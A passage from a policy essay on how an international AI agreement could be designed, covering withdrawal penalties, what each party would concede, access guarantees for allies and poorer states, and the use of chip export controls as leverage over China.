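A country can also openly leave an agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had some of the most detailed inspection rules ever written and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the rules did not keep the treaty in force after relations collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

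An AI agreement might last longer if members had to give a year's notice before leaving and lost chip deliveries and access to shared models on the day they gave it. Leaving would then harm a country every month, especially one whose hospitals and banks depended on those models.

### What each party would give up

The United States would give up the most power over deployment. It could no longer cut off an ally's users with a letter, and it would have to let foreigners learn more about its data centres. If it agreed to a training cap, it would also give up much of its lead.

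China would have to admit inspectors and declare its advanced chips, including Huawei's output and any smuggled chips. It might also have to stop its labs from publishing the weights of their most capable models, and so lose one of its best ways of winning foreign users.

Developers would lose some control over launch dates and customers. In a joint project, their staff would also lose some freedom. Belfield writes that the strictest security could mean intrusive vetting, windowless rooms, no personal phones and having to get permission to attend conferences abroad. Many researchers would rather work elsewhere, which would weaken the project.

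Allies would have to pay for the project and give up serious rival projects of their own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would lose sales whenever the members refused chips to a customer. Countries without a frontier lab could no longer attract data centres by offering weak rules.

### Access for allies and for everyone else

An agreement could promise vetted users in each member country access to a model on the same day as similar American users. If members also had to agree before cutting anyone off, Britain's AI Security Institute would probably have kept its access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

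Congress would have to write this promise into American law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically create rules that American courts can enforce. Without a statute, the Commerce Department could send an export letter anyway, and the ally could do little except protest.

An ally would be safer with a copy of the model in its own country. Belfield suggests a joint project could send weights to licensed companies or agencies in member countries, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the weights or retrained the model for something dangerous. If theft is the bigger worry, remote access with a fixed notice period might be a reasonable compromise.

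States without a frontier lab have less to bargain with. The moral case for including them is good, since a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in building it, but countries tend to get more when they have something to trade. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a system in which countries share flu samples and vaccine makers promise to provide the WHO with part of what they produce in a pandemic.

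A similar bargain for AI could offer countries remote access, training for local engineers and a fixed share of computing time. In return, they would register their chips, report attacks and refuse to host banned projects. Kenya, for example, might get enough computing time to adapt a medical model to Swahili, without receiving weights that it would have to protect from foreign spies. The AI agency would have to guarantee the share in advance. If rich members could decide each year how much to give, poor countries would have little reason to accept permanent inspections.

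### Using chips as both threat and reward

Advanced chips are the main reward in Belfield's plan, but the United States already withholds the best ones from China. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see each new safety standard as a way to exclude it. It welcomes a suggestion from OpenAI's Chris Lehane that an IAEA-style body might include China, but expects major political obstacles.

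Belfield replies that the chip controls exist anyway, and that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to get them relaxed. The agreement would formally offer that route, but Belfield also expects China to stay outside the agency at first and describes the allied project as a way to keep its lead. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that any amount of compliance would get the controls relaxed.

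The reward may also be losing value. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chip-makers were probably many years behind, so better chips could still tempt Beijing. But each year of denial gives China more reason to replace American chips, and an offer of membership will be worth much less once it has succeeded.

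Washington could make the offer more believable by publishing the conditions and starting small. For example, China might register the chips in one large data centre and let inspectors check them for a year. In return, it could buy a fixed number of better chips with limits on how fast they exchange data, making them useful for running models but poor for training the largest ones. If inspectors found no cheating, the inspections and sales would grow.

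Some of the technology meant to build trust could make lasting agreements harder. Belfield describes chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission. If Washington alone held the code, it could switch off Chinese data centres in a dispute over Taiwan, and Beijing would be foolish to depend on the chips. Several governments could instead each hold part of the code, so that none could switch the chips off alone. Engineers would still have to make that work on advanced chips without slowing them down or giving hackers a way in.
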